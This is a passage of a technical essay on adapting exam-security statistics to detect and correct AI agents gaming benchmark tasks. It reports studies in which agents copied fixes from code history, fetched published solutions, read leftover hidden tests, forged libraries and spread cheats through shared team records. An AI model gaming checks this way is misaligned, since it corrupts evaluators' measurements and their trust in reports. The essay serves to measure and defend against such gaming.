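USMLE replaced each questioned result with "Score Not Available" and did not try to estimate what the candidates would have scored without the irregularities. If a candidate passes the retest, the new result appears on the transcript, but the old one stays permanently unavailable.

The example with 20 exposed and 40 secure items shows why a corrected score can be hard to defend. The candidate's estimated ability is 0.76 from all the items and 0.41 from the secure ones alone. If the pass mark were 0.5, removing the exposed items would turn a pass into a fail. But an estimate from 40 items has a standard error of about 0.32, so the candidate's true ability could easily be on either side of the pass mark. A corrected score would also depend on the list of leaked items and on the model of how candidates answer, whereas a new exam provides fresh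 evidence. To withhold the original score, an exam body needs to conclude only that the score can't be trusted.

This can still be harsh on an innocent candidate. USMLE imposes a three-year suspension on candidates who fail the retest or don't respond in time. A candidate who fails again after the suspension may never take any of the exams again. Even a valid result on Step 3, the final exam, becomes unavailable until the candidate has valid passes on the earlier Steps.

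A failed retest is also weaker evidence of cheating here than in Chicago. The first retest for Step 1 was on 14 August 2024, more than six months after the announcement, so an honest candidate could have forgotten much of the material. USMLE also offered the retest only to candidates whose scores it had questioned, so it is hard to tell how many honest doctors would have failed under the same conditions.

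The rules apply only to passing scores, because a licensing exam is meant to keep out people who aren't competent to practise. The same rules would not suit an estimate of all candidates' average ability, because excluding suspected cheats can bias the average.

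## Which exam methods carry over to agent task suites

Psychometricians developed their methods for exams in which thousands of candidates answer each question once and leave little record of how they worked. An evaluator of AI agents usually has a few dozen models at most, several attempts at each task and a transcript of every attempt. Some exam methods don't work under these conditions, and others are much less useful because a transcript is usually better evidence than a pattern of passes and fails.

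A literature search found no published test of person-fit indices or mixture models on gamed agent attempts. The closest experiment tested for unusual behaviour on safety questions.

### Person-fit indices on safety questions

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted IRT models to 192 language models' answers to 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Most of the questions test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the safe answer counts as a pass. The researchers then tested whether lz, which measures how improbable a pattern of answers is for a given ability, could detect a model that changes its behaviour during an evaluation.

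The researchers used 196 harmful requests from one of the benchmarks, HarmBench. They added an instruction telling the model that this was an evaluation and that it should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every request, only to the category of harm where the model was weakest, or only to requests containing a trigger phrase. The researchers set the cut-off so that lz would flag 10% of 171 models that had answered without the instruction. The table shows how many runs lz flagged for each of three wordings.

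| Where the model was extra cautious | Plain wording | Persona | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its weakest category | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Requests with the trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Every request | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When the model was selectively cautious, lz caught at least 80% of the runs with every wording, but the samples are small, and 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from 49% to 94%. When the model was cautious throughout, lz caught only 35% of the runs overall, because a model that refuses more of everything looks like an ordinary but stricter model. Similarly, an agent that games nearly every task looks like a more capable agent, because few honest results remain to contradict the gamed ones.

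Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used another test to detect uniform caution. They estimated each model's ability again from 40 questions and compared the result with its known ability from earlier. Uniform caution had raised the estimate by a median of 1.69 logits, and the test caught 84% of those runs. Together, the two tests caught 94% to 97% of the runs in all three conditions. To do the same for an agent, an evaluator would need a trustworthy earlier estimate of its honest ability, which a new model doesn't have. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used other benchmark scores and the general trend as a rough substitute.

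The paper calls the extra caution sandbagging, which normally means underperforming on purpose. But HarmBench counts refusals as passes, so the caution raised the models' scores, as gaming does. The experiment is only indirect evidence about gaming. Its models gave single replies to safety questions and behaved differently because a prompt told them to, whereas a gaming agent finds and exploits a weakness during a long task.

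The cut-off would also be harder to set for agents. In this experiment it was −0.87, while the standard normal value is −1.28, which would have caught fewer of the cautious models. The researchers could find the right value because they had 171 models behaving normally. If many models in a reference group had gamed the tasks, their odd patterns would lower the cut-off and make it too lenient.

### Calibrating tasks with few models

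IRT needs a difficulty for each item, which analysts usually estimate from the results of everyone who took the test. The simulations of the gated model had 2,000 test-takers, while METR's March 2026 analysis covered 20 models, all but one of them from OpenAI or Anthropic. Even in the best case, when every test-taker has a 50% chance of passing, the standard error of an item's difficulty is 2/√N logits for N test-takers. That is 0.04 logits for 2,000 test-takers and 0.45 for 20. An error of 0.45 logits would change a 50% chance of passing to 39% or 61%. Related models probably share strengths and weaknesses, so 20 of them provide less information than 20 unrelated test-takers would.

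Even 192 models are few for estimating an item's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. If an item happens to separate them perfectly, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 38% of it in the other half on HarmBench, and 28% on another benchmark. Priors that pull extreme values towards the average raised these figures to 76% and 68%.

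Simple statistical models are safer with so little data. When METR tried several versions of its time-horizon curve, the one with a single slope for all AI models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. This counts against mixture models, which add hidden classes of people and items to the parameters of ordinary IRT.

Ordinary IRT describes agents' results fairly well. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, fitted it to public results from four coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro. When a passing result was compared with a failing one, the fitted model gave the pass the higher chance of success 92% to 95% of the time. They also found that an agent's ability is roughly the sum of one number for its language model and another for its scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. This lets evaluators combine leaderboards that share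 few complete agents, which eases the shortage of data.

A good fit doesn't show that the passes were honest, though. If stronger models are also better at finding exploits, gamed passes will follow the same pattern as honest ones. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models from the company Poolside, says that public leaderboards already contain evidence of gaming. Poolside found that all four agentic benchmarks it used could be gamed, either because the test environment contained the code's later history or because agents could find solutions on the web.

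### Tasks that look easy because agents exploit them

When many models exploit a task, its pass rate rises and its estimated difficulty in an IRT model falls. Suppose 20 equally able models attempt a task that each would honestly pass 20% of the time. If 12 of them exploit it and always pass, the overall pass rate is 68% and the estimated difficulty is 2.1 logits too low.

This can make honest agents look more suspicious than the ones that gamed. Suppose ten tasks have the same problem and the rest of the suite is sound:

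| Agent | Passes on the ten tasks | Distance from expectation, true difficulty | Distance from expectation, contaminated difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 0 | −3.3 standard deviations |
| Gaming | 10 | +6.3 standard deviations | +2.2 standard deviations |

When gamed passes contaminate the difficulty estimates, an honest agent seems to fail a group of easy tasks, which makes it look suspicious. Removing the most suspicious agents and recalculating the difficulties can help with exams, but here it would remove the honest agents first.

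Exam analysts can check whether an item leaked by comparing candidates of equal ability who could and could not have seen it. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this with benchmark questions that models may have seen in training. In one data set of 12 models, every model was new enough to have been exposed to nine of the 11 benchmarks. A larger set of 69 models included some unexposed ones, but they were so much weaker than the rest that the comparison was useless. On one benchmark, exposure appeared to help or hurt depending on the averaging method.

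In one study, each model answered both the original test questions and paraphrases of them. Models known to have trained on the test questions scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the originals than on the paraphrases, after a correction for changes in difficulty. Models trained only on legitimate practice questions showed no such gap. The equivalent for an agent is a pair of tasks that differ only in whether the exploit is available.

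The correction is necessary because paraphrasing can make a question harder. On one benchmark, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. For 47 public models, Xiao and Cheng therefore measured each model's gap relative to the median model's. This removes any advantage that all the models share, so the method can't measure how much the whole group's scores are inflated.

That matters less for a ranking. The models ranked almost identically on the original questions and the paraphrases, with a rank correlation of 0.997. But a time horizon is an absolute measure, so inflation common to every agent would still make it too long. Agents also differ more in how often they game than these models did in how much they had memorised. Cursor's sealed test reversed the order of Composer 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

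### Human time as the measure of difficulty

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so agents that exploit the task don't distort the measurement. But human times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. By one method, correcting for the noise would shorten Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by roughly 25–40%, although METR stresses that this is very uncertain.

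The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect guide to how hard agents find it. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes METR's results using a model in which a task can be harder or easier than its length predicts. One standard deviation of this difference was equivalent to making the task 4.7 times longer or shorter. A statistician who works with METR replied that some of the spread comes from errors in the estimates of human time.

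Variation this large can make honest passes look suspicious. Suppose an agent has a time horizon of two hours and a slope of β = 1. The formula gives it a 17% chance of passing a ten-hour task. If the task is one standard deviation easier for agents than its length suggests, the chance is 48%, and a pass is unremarkable. A person-fit index based on human times needs a cut-off that allows for this variation.

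Agents can also have special skills. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at a machine-learning research task in METR's RE-Bench that Opus 4.5 had failed on every attempt. METR thought these passes were legitimate because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of optimisation work. A person-fit index would flag the same results as suspicious. METR had found that OpenAI's o3 gamed 30% of its RE-Bench attempts, so unexpected success on these tasks could mean either skill or gaming.

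Another option is to predict difficulty from the task itself. Ge and colleagues did this using the problem statement, the tests, the reference solution and the surrounding code. On tasks their model had not seen, they could tell a pass from a fail in 76–84% of pairs, less often than with difficulties estimated from results. They did not use this to look for gaming, but a task that agents pass far more often than predicted is a good candidate for an audit. The predictions would be less useful if gaming had distorted most of the difficulties used to train the model.

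*BRIDGE* (2026) converts task difficulties estimated from models' results into human completion times. This could save evaluators from timing people on every new task, but gamed passes would make long tasks appear short. Evaluators should therefore remove gamed attempts before converting.

### What repeated attempts add

An evaluator can run an agent on the same task many times, whereas an exam usually records one answer per question and can't show whether a candidate would have answered differently on another day. If the agent games some attempts and works honestly on others, the honest attempts are evidence of whether it can do the task. They are better evidence than a prediction from other tasks of similar length, although the agent may have gamed the attempts where its honest work was failing.

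Item response theory (IRT) was designed for single answers, and the usual ways of adapting it to repeated attempts can hide evidence of gaming. For a benchmark with several attempts per task, Ge and colleagues recorded a pass if at least half the attempts passed. Under that rule, an agent that honestly fails three of six attempts and games the other three gets a pass. Their alternative counts every attempt separately, but assumes that the attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success. With either method, the evaluator has to decide how to score the gamed attempts before combining the results.

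Repeated attempts are far from independent, as the many unanimous results in METR's data show. If the correlation between attempts at a task is r, then n attempts provide about as much information about the agent's general pass rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. One alternative model that METR tried assumes a correlation of 0.1, which makes six attempts worth four. If the correlation is 0.8, they are worth only 1.2.

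Treating repeated attempts at a task as independent can make evidence of gaming look much stronger than it is. Suppose an agent passes all six attempts at a task. The evaluator's initial probability of gaming is 20%, and an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, compared with 95% for a gamed one. If the attempts were independent, the six passes would multiply the odds of gaming by 9.5⁶, or about 735,000, making gaming virtually certain. But suppose instead that all attempts at a task have the same result, with honest attempts passing on 10% of such tasks and gamed attempts on 95%. Six passes then multiply the odds by only 9.5, the same as one pass, and the probability of gaming is 70%.

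Passes by different models can also be related. IRT assumes that once we know the models' abilities and a task's difficulty, one model's result doesn't help to predict another's. An exploit breaks this assumption, because one model's gamed pass shows that the task can be gamed, so other models' passes are more likely to be gamed too. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found that gaming depended heavily on the task. Its main detector flagged most runs on one benchmark, but no agent gamed any of a set of mathematics problems.

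The same study found that models game tasks in different ways. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, accounted for 24 of the 36 instances of gaming. In 22 of those 24, the agent looked at which test questions had failed and wrote training examples to cover them. In three of the four instances involving GPT models, the agent reran the same procedure with different random seeds and kept the best result. A statistical model that treats all gaming as one class, with a single probability of success, would not capture this difference.

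### Gaming that changes with the setting

Many exam models divide people into cheaters and honest candidates, which is a reasonable simplification for someone who has bought leaked questions. It fits agents less well, because an agent's gaming depends much more on its instructions and on what it has just seen. In Prasad and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 gamed 62% of attempts with the basic prompt and 38% when the prompt included a rule about validation.

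The strongest evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem from ImpossibleBench with one faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking the instructions. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that could see a record of one another's work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

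Some agents cheated without seeing an example. Vaid told some lone agents that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents with an empty team record who weren't told this, 4 of 68 cheated. Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated.

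The effect persisted within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the figures were 39% and 32%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* similarly found that agents in its series of games almost always reused a hack after using it once.

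A fixed label of "cheater" may suit a run in which the agent keeps its memory between tasks, but not a set of fresh attempts. Labeling each attempt separately can represent both cases. If the agent keeps its memory, the order of tasks also matters, because an exploit in the third task can change how it approaches the fourth.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, in which agents could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the task made a large difference even in the same kind of network. The model also mattered, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

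Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Agents in most task suites can't see one another's attempts, so the results apply more directly to teams that share a code repository, a record or a memory. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes one such team, which was proving theorems. One agent found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform put every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

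An IRT model would count those results as 34 separate signs of great ability, although they all came from one flaw in the grader. When agents share their work, the evaluator should treat the whole team's run as one observation and repeat the run with new teams to measure the uncertainty.

### Where transcripts replace answer patterns

An evaluator with transcripts can check what an agent did instead of inferring it from passes and fails, but transcripts are not always enough to identify gaming. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task description, the transcript and the outcome, and asked whether the agent had gamed the task. The model flagged 35% of the gamed attempts and 62.5% of the honest ones, so Youden's J was about −0.28.

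The judges used by Gabor and colleagues and by Prasad and colleagues were much more successful, but they had different evidence, such as the submitted code or the scores on hidden tests. The attempts may also have been easier to classify. *BenchShield* points out that the transcript shows what the agent tried, the grader's code shows which actions could affect the result, and the outcome record shows whether they did. Evaluators should keep all three.

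Answer patterns are most useful when the transcript shows nothing unusual, as when a model has memorised a solution. METR used a version of the exam test for leaked questions when it recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the public tasks. Leaving out those tasks changed the horizon by only 5–10% for most other models, but Opus 4.6's fell by more. The larger drop could have come from memorisation or from skill on those tasks, though METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the research tasks that caused the drop.

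### Which methods evaluators can use

The table gives a verdict on each family of methods.

| Method | Verdict | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Retest under secure conditions | Usable now | Tasks whose exploits the evaluator can close |
| Comparison of exposed and secure tasks | Usable now as a warning sign | A list of exposed tasks, and secure tasks that need the same skills |
| Person-fit indices | Usable with changes, to select attempts for audit | Difficulties that gaming has not distorted, dozens of tasks and a cut-off based on honest attempts |
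| Gated mixture models | Usable with changes | Known exploitable and secure tasks, and an audit verdict on each attempt |
| Mixture models that find cheaters and leaked items unaided | Not usable | Hundreds of models or more, many of them honest on the exploitable tasks |
| Answer-copying indices | Not usable in their exam form | Solutions by agents that had no access to the published answer |

Retesting depends least on the assumptions of IRT. It worked in Chicago without a model of how students answer, and the same agent can be retested many times. Comparing exposed and secure tasks requires more caution, because a difference in scores may reflect skill at particular tasks rather than gaming. If the evaluator uses human completion times to adjust for difficulty, the margin of error should also include the noise in those times.

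Person-fit indices can help an evaluator decide which transcripts to read first, especially when an agent has passed several tasks far beyond its usual level. They shouldn't change the score, because they can't identify which passes were gamed and can miss an agent that games almost everything. Researchers should test the indices on attempts already known to be gamed or honest before using them even to choose transcripts. Prasad and colleagues have labelled attempts, but from only a handful of agents, too few to calibrate a separate difficulty for each task.

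The gated model needs more extensive changes. It should label each attempt, rather than each agent, as gamed or honest, take task difficulties from human completion times or another outside measure, and allow for correlation between attempts at the same task. The audit's verdicts then provide most of the information about which attempts were gamed, while the IRT part uses the agent's honest work elsewhere to estimate how it would have done on the gamed tasks. That estimate still assumes that the gamed tasks were no harder for the agent than others with the same measured difficulty.

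Answer-copying indices such as omega compare test-takers' choices among a few fixed options, so they don't apply to a program or a proof. Text-similarity measures can replace them when an agent copies a published solution, but they will miss an agent that borrows only the method. In the experiment where Vaid first showed agents a working cheat, every agent that cheated wrote its own code.

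## Re-running tasks with the exploit closed

In a sealed rerun, the evaluator closes the exploit and runs the same agent on the same tasks again, much as Chicago retested its classrooms. The pass rate in the rerun, S, estimates honest capability without an audit of the original attempts or a model of task difficulty. Combined with an audit, it also gives the counterfactual pass rate. Since S should equal (H + qG)/N,

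q = (S × N − H) / G

An evaluator who has S doesn't need q to score the same agent on the same tasks. But with a measured q, the evaluator can see how far off each scoring rule was and make an informed guess about similar runs that would cost too much to repeat.

### Which attempts to repeat

Repeating only the gamed attempts takes fewer runs, but it overestimates an agent that turns to an exploit after its own work has failed. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that an agent has an honest capability of 40% and its record shows 40 honest passes, 30 gamed passes and 30 fails. Repeating the 30 gamed attempts with the exploit closed would produce 12 passes on average, for a total of 52%. This is too high because the agent had already failed each of those attempts once and gets a second chance at them, while its honest passes are not repeated. Repeating all 100 attempts gives 40% on average,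 and the formula then gives a q of zero, which is correct.

*PBT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of software testing, repeated more than the affected runs but not the whole benchmark. A fault in its harness had left backup files where agents could read them, and agents opened the files in 383 of 4,800 runs. The benchmark runs each model three times on each problem. If an agent had opened a backup in any of the three runs, the researchers repeated all three, for a total of 672 runs. They detected no effect of the backups on scores (p = 0.31), so they describe the rerun as a hygiene measure rather than a correction.

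### How to close an exploit

The evaluator first has to find out how agents reach the answer. Transcripts show the routes agents have already used, and a deliberate attack can uncover others. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that directs a coding agent to look for ways to get full marks without doing the tasks. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

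The next step is to close the exploit in the environment where the agent works. Luo and colleagues describe a SWE-bench Pro task in which the agent copied the official fix from the code's history. One of the task's settings also named the change that contained the fix, but the test software never used that setting, so editing it would not have closed the exploit. Closing it required removing the history from the agent's own copy of the code. After that, the agent's original command failed when the researchers replayed it, and new attempts produced legitimate passes.

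The second repair concerned a task from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, in which agents had to describe the links and joints of an industrial robot from files of its 3D shape. Three models had each found a published description online, in different places. Blocking those addresses would probably have left others open, so the repair cut off the outside network altogether. Each model then made three fresh attempts, and only one of the nine passed (11%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 44%). In that attempt, Claude Fable 5 worked out the joints from the shapes. The task was therefore still solvable, but these models could seldom solve it without a published description.

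In the third case, the first repair blocked the route through the code's history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the environment. The task appeared secure when the original exploit was replayed, but in one of seven fresh attempts the agent found and read the copy. After the researchers removed it, new attempts by two models produced one legitimate pass and no access to the hidden test.

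A round in which no attempt finds an exploit is reassuring only if it includes enough attempts. If each attempt had a one-in-seven chance of finding a leftover copy, four attempts would all miss it 54% of the time. An evaluator would need 20 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. Luo and colleagues accordingly claim only that the agents they tested did not reach the protected information in the attempts they allowed. Their evidence comes from three tasks.

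The evaluator also has to check that honest work can still pass. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revised version of the benchmark, that each task's official solution passes and an empty submission fails. This is a weak check, because the tests were designed around the official solution. The team used a stronger check when it rewrote a task's instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the official solution, wrote a solution from the new instructions, and the team kept the rewrite only if that solution passed.

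The new attempts need their own audit, because closing one exploit can push agents towards another. When Dan and colleagues cut off network access, some agents that could not download a software library forged one. Gemini did so in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and a model called Inkling invented a library version. These attempts passed in the agents' own environments but failed when the researchers applied only the submitted changes to a clean copy of the task and graded that. Grading on a clean copy does not expose a forgery inside the submission, so the researchers also inspected the submissions.

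Developers can follow the same procedure before publishing any score. For its Laguna models, Poolside first removed the leaked history, reported only scores from the repaired environments, and then audited the runs. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* says the audit found no significant gaming.

### Cursor's sealed rerun of SWE-bench Pro

Cursor's audit of Opus 4.8 covered 731 attempts, and Jain reports the three figures needed to calculate q.

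| | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Passes with the exploits open | 87.1% |
| Passes that retrieved the fix (63% of the passes) | 54.9% |
| Other passes | 32.2% |
| Passes in the sealed rerun | 73.0% |

The implied q is (73.0 − 32.2)/54.9, or 0.74, so Opus could apparently have earned about three-quarters of its gamed passes without the exploit. Scoring them as failures would have given 32%, 41 points below the sealed score, while scoring them as passes gave a result 14 points too high.

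Discarding the gamed passes gives 71%, close to the sealed score, but this agreement is fragile. The auditor also found retrieval in failed attempts, between 16 and 81 of the 94, depending on how many attempts used both the web and the code's history. Discarding those as well would raise the estimate to between 75% and 95%.

The value of q depends on the auditor's accuracy, but not strongly. It would be 0.69 if 53% of passes had actually retrieved the fix, and 0.78 if 73% had. Chance in the sealed run could shift q by up to about 0.06 in either direction, assuming one attempt per task. The sealed score of 73.0% doesn't depend on the auditor.

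The result does depend on how the exploit is closed. Cursor deleted the code's history before each attempt and blocked internet access except to a list of package registries, the sites that distribute software libraries. An honest agent may lose something useful as well. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) notes that some bug reports link to pages or images the agent then can't open, but accepts this loss because leaked answers are a greater risk. If closing the exploit made Opus lose two points of honest passes, its honest capability would be 75% and q would be 0.78.

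The 73.0% could also be too high, because the model may have continued gaming tasks or may have memorised some fixes. Registries distribute later releases of the same projects, which may contain the fixes, and Jain describes no audit of the sealed attempts.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Composer 2.5, which competes with Opus, and Jain recommends tests built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Composer had the largest drop in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Jain doesn't report how many times Composer passed by retrieving the fix. Its q is at most 0.72, the value if it retrieved the fix in every pass, and would be 0.45 if it did so in half of them.

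Even for one model, the drop in score varies with its settings. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points in the sealed run at its maximum effort setting but only 3.8 at the "high" setting, two levels below. The open and sealed runs should therefore use the same model, software and budget.

### Tasks that reject honest work

Two other reruns point to a similar loss. Before revising the benchmark, Dan and colleagues saw a frontier model copy official solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved 237 of those tasks again, or 68% (95% interval 62% to 72%). This is the success rate of fresh attempts at the gamed tasks, so it will be higher than q if the model copied solutions after failing to write its own.

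The other rerun comes from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate revision by Pujun Zheng and colleagues that blocks sites that host code, hides test files and refines 102 tasks. Dan and colleagues report that with leakage blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Two runs under identical conditions should on average produce equal numbers of both changes, so chance probably accounts for about 15 of the losses. The remaining 171 would lower the pass rate by 23 percentage points if the comparison covered all 731 tasks.

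An agent that fails one of these sealed runs may still be able to do the work, because OpenAI found that the tests for some of the original tasks reject correct solutions. For example, one task asked agents to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". A copy of the official solution would pass, but a reasonable solution written from the instructions would fail. After OpenAI clarified the instructions, all five systems it compared solved the task, which none had solved before.

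The measured q therefore reflects both the agent's ability and faults in the tasks. On the 642 tasks that remained after the revision, with the network closed, Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 95.5%. These scores suggest that some of the passes Opus 4.8 lost with the exploit closed were on tasks whose tests would have rejected good work, though they aren't directly comparable with Cursor's 73.0%, because Opus 5 is a newer model and the team had removed 89 tasks.

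### The largest measured gaps

HackDetect's paired comparisons show much larger losses. Shao and colleagues calculated the gap between the score with a shortcut and the score without it in five cases:

| Case | Gap | Where the comparison score came from |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench: the grader gave an empty submission full marks | 1.00 | Rescoring with a check that the submission was valid |
| EdgeBench: a loophole in the scoring | 0.859 | Paired scores from the benchmark's creators |
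| EdgeBench: feedback that revealed the target | 0.835 | Paired scores from the benchmark's creators |
| A causal-discovery problem whose variables were listed in a revealing order | 0.621 | The same problem without the revealing order |
| Frontier Science: the solution was in a published paper | 0.447 | Attempts at the same tasks that did not use the paper |

For comparison, Opus 4.8 lost an average of 0.26 passes (1 − q) for each gamed pass in Cursor's rerun. The five cases don't represent gaming in general. Shao and colleagues could calculate a gap only where they had a defensible comparison score, and they don't treat the results as averages for any benchmark. An empty submission contains no honest work, so its gap had to be 1.00. The researchers built the causal-discovery problem themselves as a test.

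The Frontier Science comparison covers ordinary attempts, but it is less clean than a rerun with the exploit closed. Attempts that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403, a difference of 0.447. If the gap comes from those two groups, the agents' own behavior determined which group each attempt fell into. An agent that was already struggling may have been more likely to look for the paper, or less likely to find it, and either would distort the comparison.

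### What another model's results can suggest

When a newer model games the tasks less than its predecessor did, its results resemble a rerun with the exploit closed and take no extra work to get. The table uses Luo and colleagues' counts to show how often the newer model passed tasks the older one had passed.

| Older and newer model | Passed by the newer model, of tasks the older one gamed | Passed by the newer model, of the older one's other passes |
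|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, SWE-bench Pro | 24 of 36 | 12 of 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, SWE-bench Pro | 63 to 71 of 71 | 25 to 33 of 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench | 6 of 10 | 62 of 68 |

Fable 5.1 failed 13 tasks that Fable 5 had passed, and 12 of those passes had been violations. Fable 5 seems to have relied on the exploit for at least a third of its gamed passes. On SWE-bench Pro, Astra failed only eight tasks that Sol had passed, although all 71 violations disappeared. Even if all eight failures were on gamed tasks, Astra passed 89% of the tasks that Sol had gamed.

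These percentages are only rough evidence about q, because they measure what the newer model can do, and Astra may have solved tasks that Sol could not. The agents' access to the code's history and the internet may also have differed. A few of the newer models' passes were also unearned. Four of Fable 5.1's 36 passes were violations, so it may have passed as few as 20 of the 36 gamed tasks honestly.

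A newer model can also fail for reasons unrelated to its predecessor's ability. Fable 5.1 passed only 36 of the 70 original SWE-bench Pro tasks in this comparison, but it passed 99.1% of the repaired tasks in Dan and colleagues' sealed test. Faulty tasks or a difference in set-up could explain much of the gap. Fable 5.1's failures on tasks that Fable 5 passed are therefore weak evidence that Fable 5 could not have done the work.

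An older model's honest passes are another hint, since a stronger successor could probably have passed the same tasks honestly. Fable 5 gamed 39 of the 70 tasks in the full sample, and Opus 4.7 had passed 25 of those 39 without a violation. That suggests q is about 0.64 or higher, though Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one. None of these comparisons can replace a rerun of the model whose score is in question.

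### Telling the agent not to cheat

Instructing an agent not to cheat takes less work than rebuilding an environment, and it lets an honest agent keep its access to the web. In *CHEATBENCH*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two reminders on four agents. Their benchmark gives agents difficult assignments in ten categories, most of which include a planted opportunity to cheat. One reminder told the agent to solve the problem itself and submit its own work. The other was "Don't cheat!" The table shows the average cheating score across the categories.

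| Agent | No reminder | "Don't cheat!" | "Own work" reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | 13.1% | 16.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 36.7% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 58.9% | 79.6% |

Gemini cheated more with the "own work" reminder than with no reminder. Cheating rates also differed widely between categories, which the averages don't show. Even when told "Don't cheat!", Fable 5.1 opened a planted proof in 60% of the mathematics assignments, although it never cheated in most of the other categories.

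More specific warnings work better, but evaluators can only name exploits they know about. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni placed solutions and tests in a folder that agents could open, then varied the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs without a warning, 15.9% with a vague warning about vulnerabilities, and none when told to avoid files containing solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the vague warning, and was still 16.3% when the instructions named the folder. In one run, GLM-5.2 executed the scripts in the forbidden folder and reasoned that the rule prohibited only reading them.

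The wording of an instruction can matter more than its clarity. In a small replication of METR's RE-Bench finding, OpenAI's o3 was asked to speed up a training script, and a language-model judge marked all ten attempts as gamed. Telling the agent that it couldn't simply copy the reference model made no difference. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the count to three in ten. With so few attempts, the rate under that warning could be anywhere from 11% to 60%, and the judge had been only lightly tested.

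A reminder can still help to estimate q if the evaluator audits the attempts both with and without it. Suppose an agent passes 70% of its attempts without the reminder, including 30% that it gamed. With the reminder, it passes 60%, including 10% that it gamed. Gamed passes fell by 20 points but total passes fell by only 10, so about half of the attempts that were no longer gamed must have become honest passes, and q is about 0.5 for those attempts. The remaining gamed passes leave honest capability between 50% and 60%, a narrower range than the original 40% to 70%.

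Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. It is valid only if the reminder affects the score by changing how often the agent games, and in no other way. The reminder might break this condition by also making the agent avoid legitimate documentation, try harder, or hide its gaming from the auditor. The estimate also doesn't cover the attempts that the agent games despite the reminder, which may be the ones where it most needs the exploit.

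CheatBench's results can't be used to estimate what an agent can do, because agents can't pass some of its tasks honestly. In one, agents count the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, but the checker accepts only a planted number unrelated to the picture. The benchmark measures the tendency to cheat, so a low cheating rate after a reminder doesn't show how well the agent would have done honestly.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a comparison of agent software, describes an evaluation that first relied on a rule in the prompt and later blocked network access. In runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. The DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network. That difference could reflect which tasks the agents chose to look up,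 so it does not measure how much fetching the fix raised the pass rate. The researchers discarded all pass rates from runs with web access and used only offline runs.

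## Combining the evidence into one reported estimate

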